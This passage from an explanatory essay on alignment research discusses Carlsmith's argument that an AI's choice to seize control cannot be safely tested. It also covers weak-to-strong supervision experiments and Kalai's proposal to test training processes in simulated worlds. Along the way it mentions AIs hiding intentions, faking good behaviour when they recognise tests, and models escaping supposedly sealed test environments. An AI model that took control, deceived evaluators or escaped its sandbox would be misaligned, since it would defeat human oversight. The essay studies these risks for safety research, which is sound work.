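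People who take the danger seriously reply that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Similarly, a chess engine's moves against a human player are hard to predict, but it's easy to predict that the engine will win. A well-behaved chatbot is evidence against a forecast about superintelligence only if chatbots are a good guide to how a superintelligence would work. If the danger comes from abilities that current systems lack, people who worry only about what current systems can demonstrate would be unprepared for it.

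The critics don't find these examples persuasive. They argue that physicists can be confident about the atom because they have timed the decay of many others, and that the chess comparison works only if people and AI will be opponents in a game that only one can win. They want a positive reason to expect a new kind of danger that people couldn't handle as it arose, since otherwise anyone could make up any danger.

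The critics have the stronger argument about the atom, but they sometimes wrongly treat a forecast as unlikely because it is hard to test. It is more useful to ask why greater capability would make an alignment method necessary. Suppose someone thinks that aligning a superintelligence will require interpretability because very capable models can hide their intentions. If so, black-box audits should miss more flaws as models become more capable, and clumsy deception should probably appear before skilled deception. Researchers can look for both now. But if someone limits the claim to future systems without giving such a reason, researchers can't test it with present evidence.

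### The test that nobody can run safely

Waiting until the more capable systems exist may not settle the matter either. In an essay on controlling the motivations of advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the decisive test is too dangerous to run. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A sufficiently capable AI will sometimes have a real opportunity to take control away from people.
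2. If nothing else prevents this, safety depends on the AI's choosing not to take the opportunity.
3. The only direct way to find out what it would choose is to give it a real opportunity.
4. If it then takes control, nobody can correct the mistake and try again.
5. Developers therefore have to predict its behaviour in dangerous situations from its behaviour in safe ones.

Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". It gets harder as systems improve, because fewer situations are safe. An AI extremely good at manipulating people might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one extremely good at hacking might be dangerous to run on a computer with ordinary security. Some situations are also impossible to arrange, such as one where somebody really has cured cancer.

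Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. People are often rightly confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. An AI only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. Developers can also study an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can study a person, by running it through a huge range of safe situations and seeing how changes to its training affect its behaviour. He thinks that if they can also make sure it isn't faking good behaviour, the remaining step from safe situations to dangerous ones becomes much easier.

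Carlsmith's argument implies that neither side of a dispute over whether human feedback is necessary can safely demonstrate what a superintelligence trained without it would do if given a chance to take over. Those who think feedback is necessary also can't safely demonstrate that a system trained with it wouldn't take over. The argument doesn't imply that interpretability is necessary either. Carlsmith lists the opacity of AI systems as one difficulty among several, and leaves open how much behavioural study and interpretability tools can achieve together.

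It applies only when a failed test would be a catastrophe. Developers could still safely check whether a very capable system gives accurate medical advice, as long as other safeguards kept it from doing anything worse than giving bad advice.

### Following a trend upwards

One partial remedy is to measure how much a component matters in models of increasing size and extend the trend. Suppose that leaving out human feedback raises the misalignment rate by 8 percentage points in a model with 1 billion parameters, by 5 points at 10 billion and by 2 points at 100 billion. If the effect keeps falling by 3 points with each tenfold increase in size, leaving out human feedback will lower the misalignment rate by 1 point at a trillion parameters.

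Extrapolating from existing models assumes that nothing new happens between the largest model tested and the one people care about. This is doubtful if larger models gain abilities that change why they misbehave or what the tests measure. For example, the gap in behaviour between models trained with and without human feedback might shrink only because larger models recognise tests more often and behave well in them either way.

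Effects don't always carry over, even between existing models. The documents about well-behaved AIs that worked so well in *Alignment Pretraining* made little difference in realistic chats when OpenAI tried them in a more capable model. (The two experiments also trained their models differently, so size may not be the reason.)

Researchers can test whether a trend holds across the model sizes they have by predicting the largest model's result from the smaller ones before training it. If the prediction fails, they should not extend the trend further. A correct prediction gives them more reason to trust the trend for the next model, but not for one a thousand times larger.

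### Weak supervisors and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Human feedback could then be inadequate, and some researchers conclude that aligning such systems will require something else, such as AI assistance for the human judges. Weak-to-strong experiments imitate this situation by using a small model in place of the human. The small model labels examples, and researchers train a larger model on those labels and compare it with a copy trained on correct answers.

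If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the copy 90% and the student 75%, the student has closed half the gap:

(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

A student that copied its supervisor, including its mistakes, would close none of the gap. But a large model may have already learned the task in pretraining, in which case the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

The early experiments by Burns and colleagues used models that are now several generations old. Strong student models consistently did better than their weak supervisors. GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor and an extra training term that rewarded confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning on the weak supervisors' labels left students far short of their full ability, which suggested that RLHF might work poorly on superhuman models without further improvements.

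EleutherAI, an open research group, later studied two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, and found the same effect on all 21 language datasets it tried. Most of its attempts to strengthen the effect failed, and only a version of the confidence term showed signs of helping consistently. Mathematical work on classification tasks suggests one reason for the limit. Training pushes the student to agree with its supervisor, and the more closely it agrees, the less it can improve on the supervisor's answers. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, 2026) analysed the dangers in terms of bias, which is error that leans consistently in one direction, and variance, which is error that changes from one training sample to another.

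These results refute the claim that a model can never do better than the supervisor that labelled its training data. They don't show that human feedback will be enough for superhuman systems. That would follow only if the gap between a small model and a large one resembled the gap between people and a superhuman system, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks in these experiments, while a superhuman system might do work that nobody has ever written about. People may also make different mistakes from small models, perhaps ones that are easier for a student model to learn. The student models in these experiments also presumably weren't trying to deceive anyone.

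### Training models in simulated worlds

In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes a way to observe disasters without risking a real one. He would test the program that trains a model instead of the finished model. Researchers would create many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated inhabitants, and definition of failure, which could be as simple as the AI killing everyone. They would run the training program separately in each world, release the resulting model there, and continue the simulation to see what happened in the long term.

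If researchers draw the worlds at random from some source and the program fails in none of them, it will probably succeed in another world from the same source. By the rule of three, 300 worlds without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Kalai has presented this as an idea, and nobody has yet made it practical.

Simulated worlds would be well suited to testing claims of necessity. Researchers could run an ablation, using one training program with human feedback and another without it in the same 300 worlds, and compare how often takeover occurs. According to Carlsmith's argument, they could not run that experiment in the real world. Evaluation awareness might also be less of a problem, because a model that had learned only from its own simulated world would have no outside knowledge to compare that world with.

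The result applies to us only if the real world could plausibly have come from the same source as the simulated ones. Kalai acknowledges this, and argues that testing in a wide variety of worlds is safer than relying on a single simulation that might be wrong, just as a drug that works in many different people is more likely to work in the next one. That is reasonable, but variety helps only if it covers the features that matter. If every simulated society notices a takeover attempt within a day and ours would take a month, 300 successes in simulation could be badly misleading.

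Comparing two training programs in 300 worlds would also be expensive, since it would mean training 600 models. The first experiments would therefore have to use small models in simple worlds, and their results would apply to large models only if the trend across sizes held. Using more capable models would avoid that assumption but bring back some of the danger, since AI models have already broken out of test environments that their developers thought were sealed.
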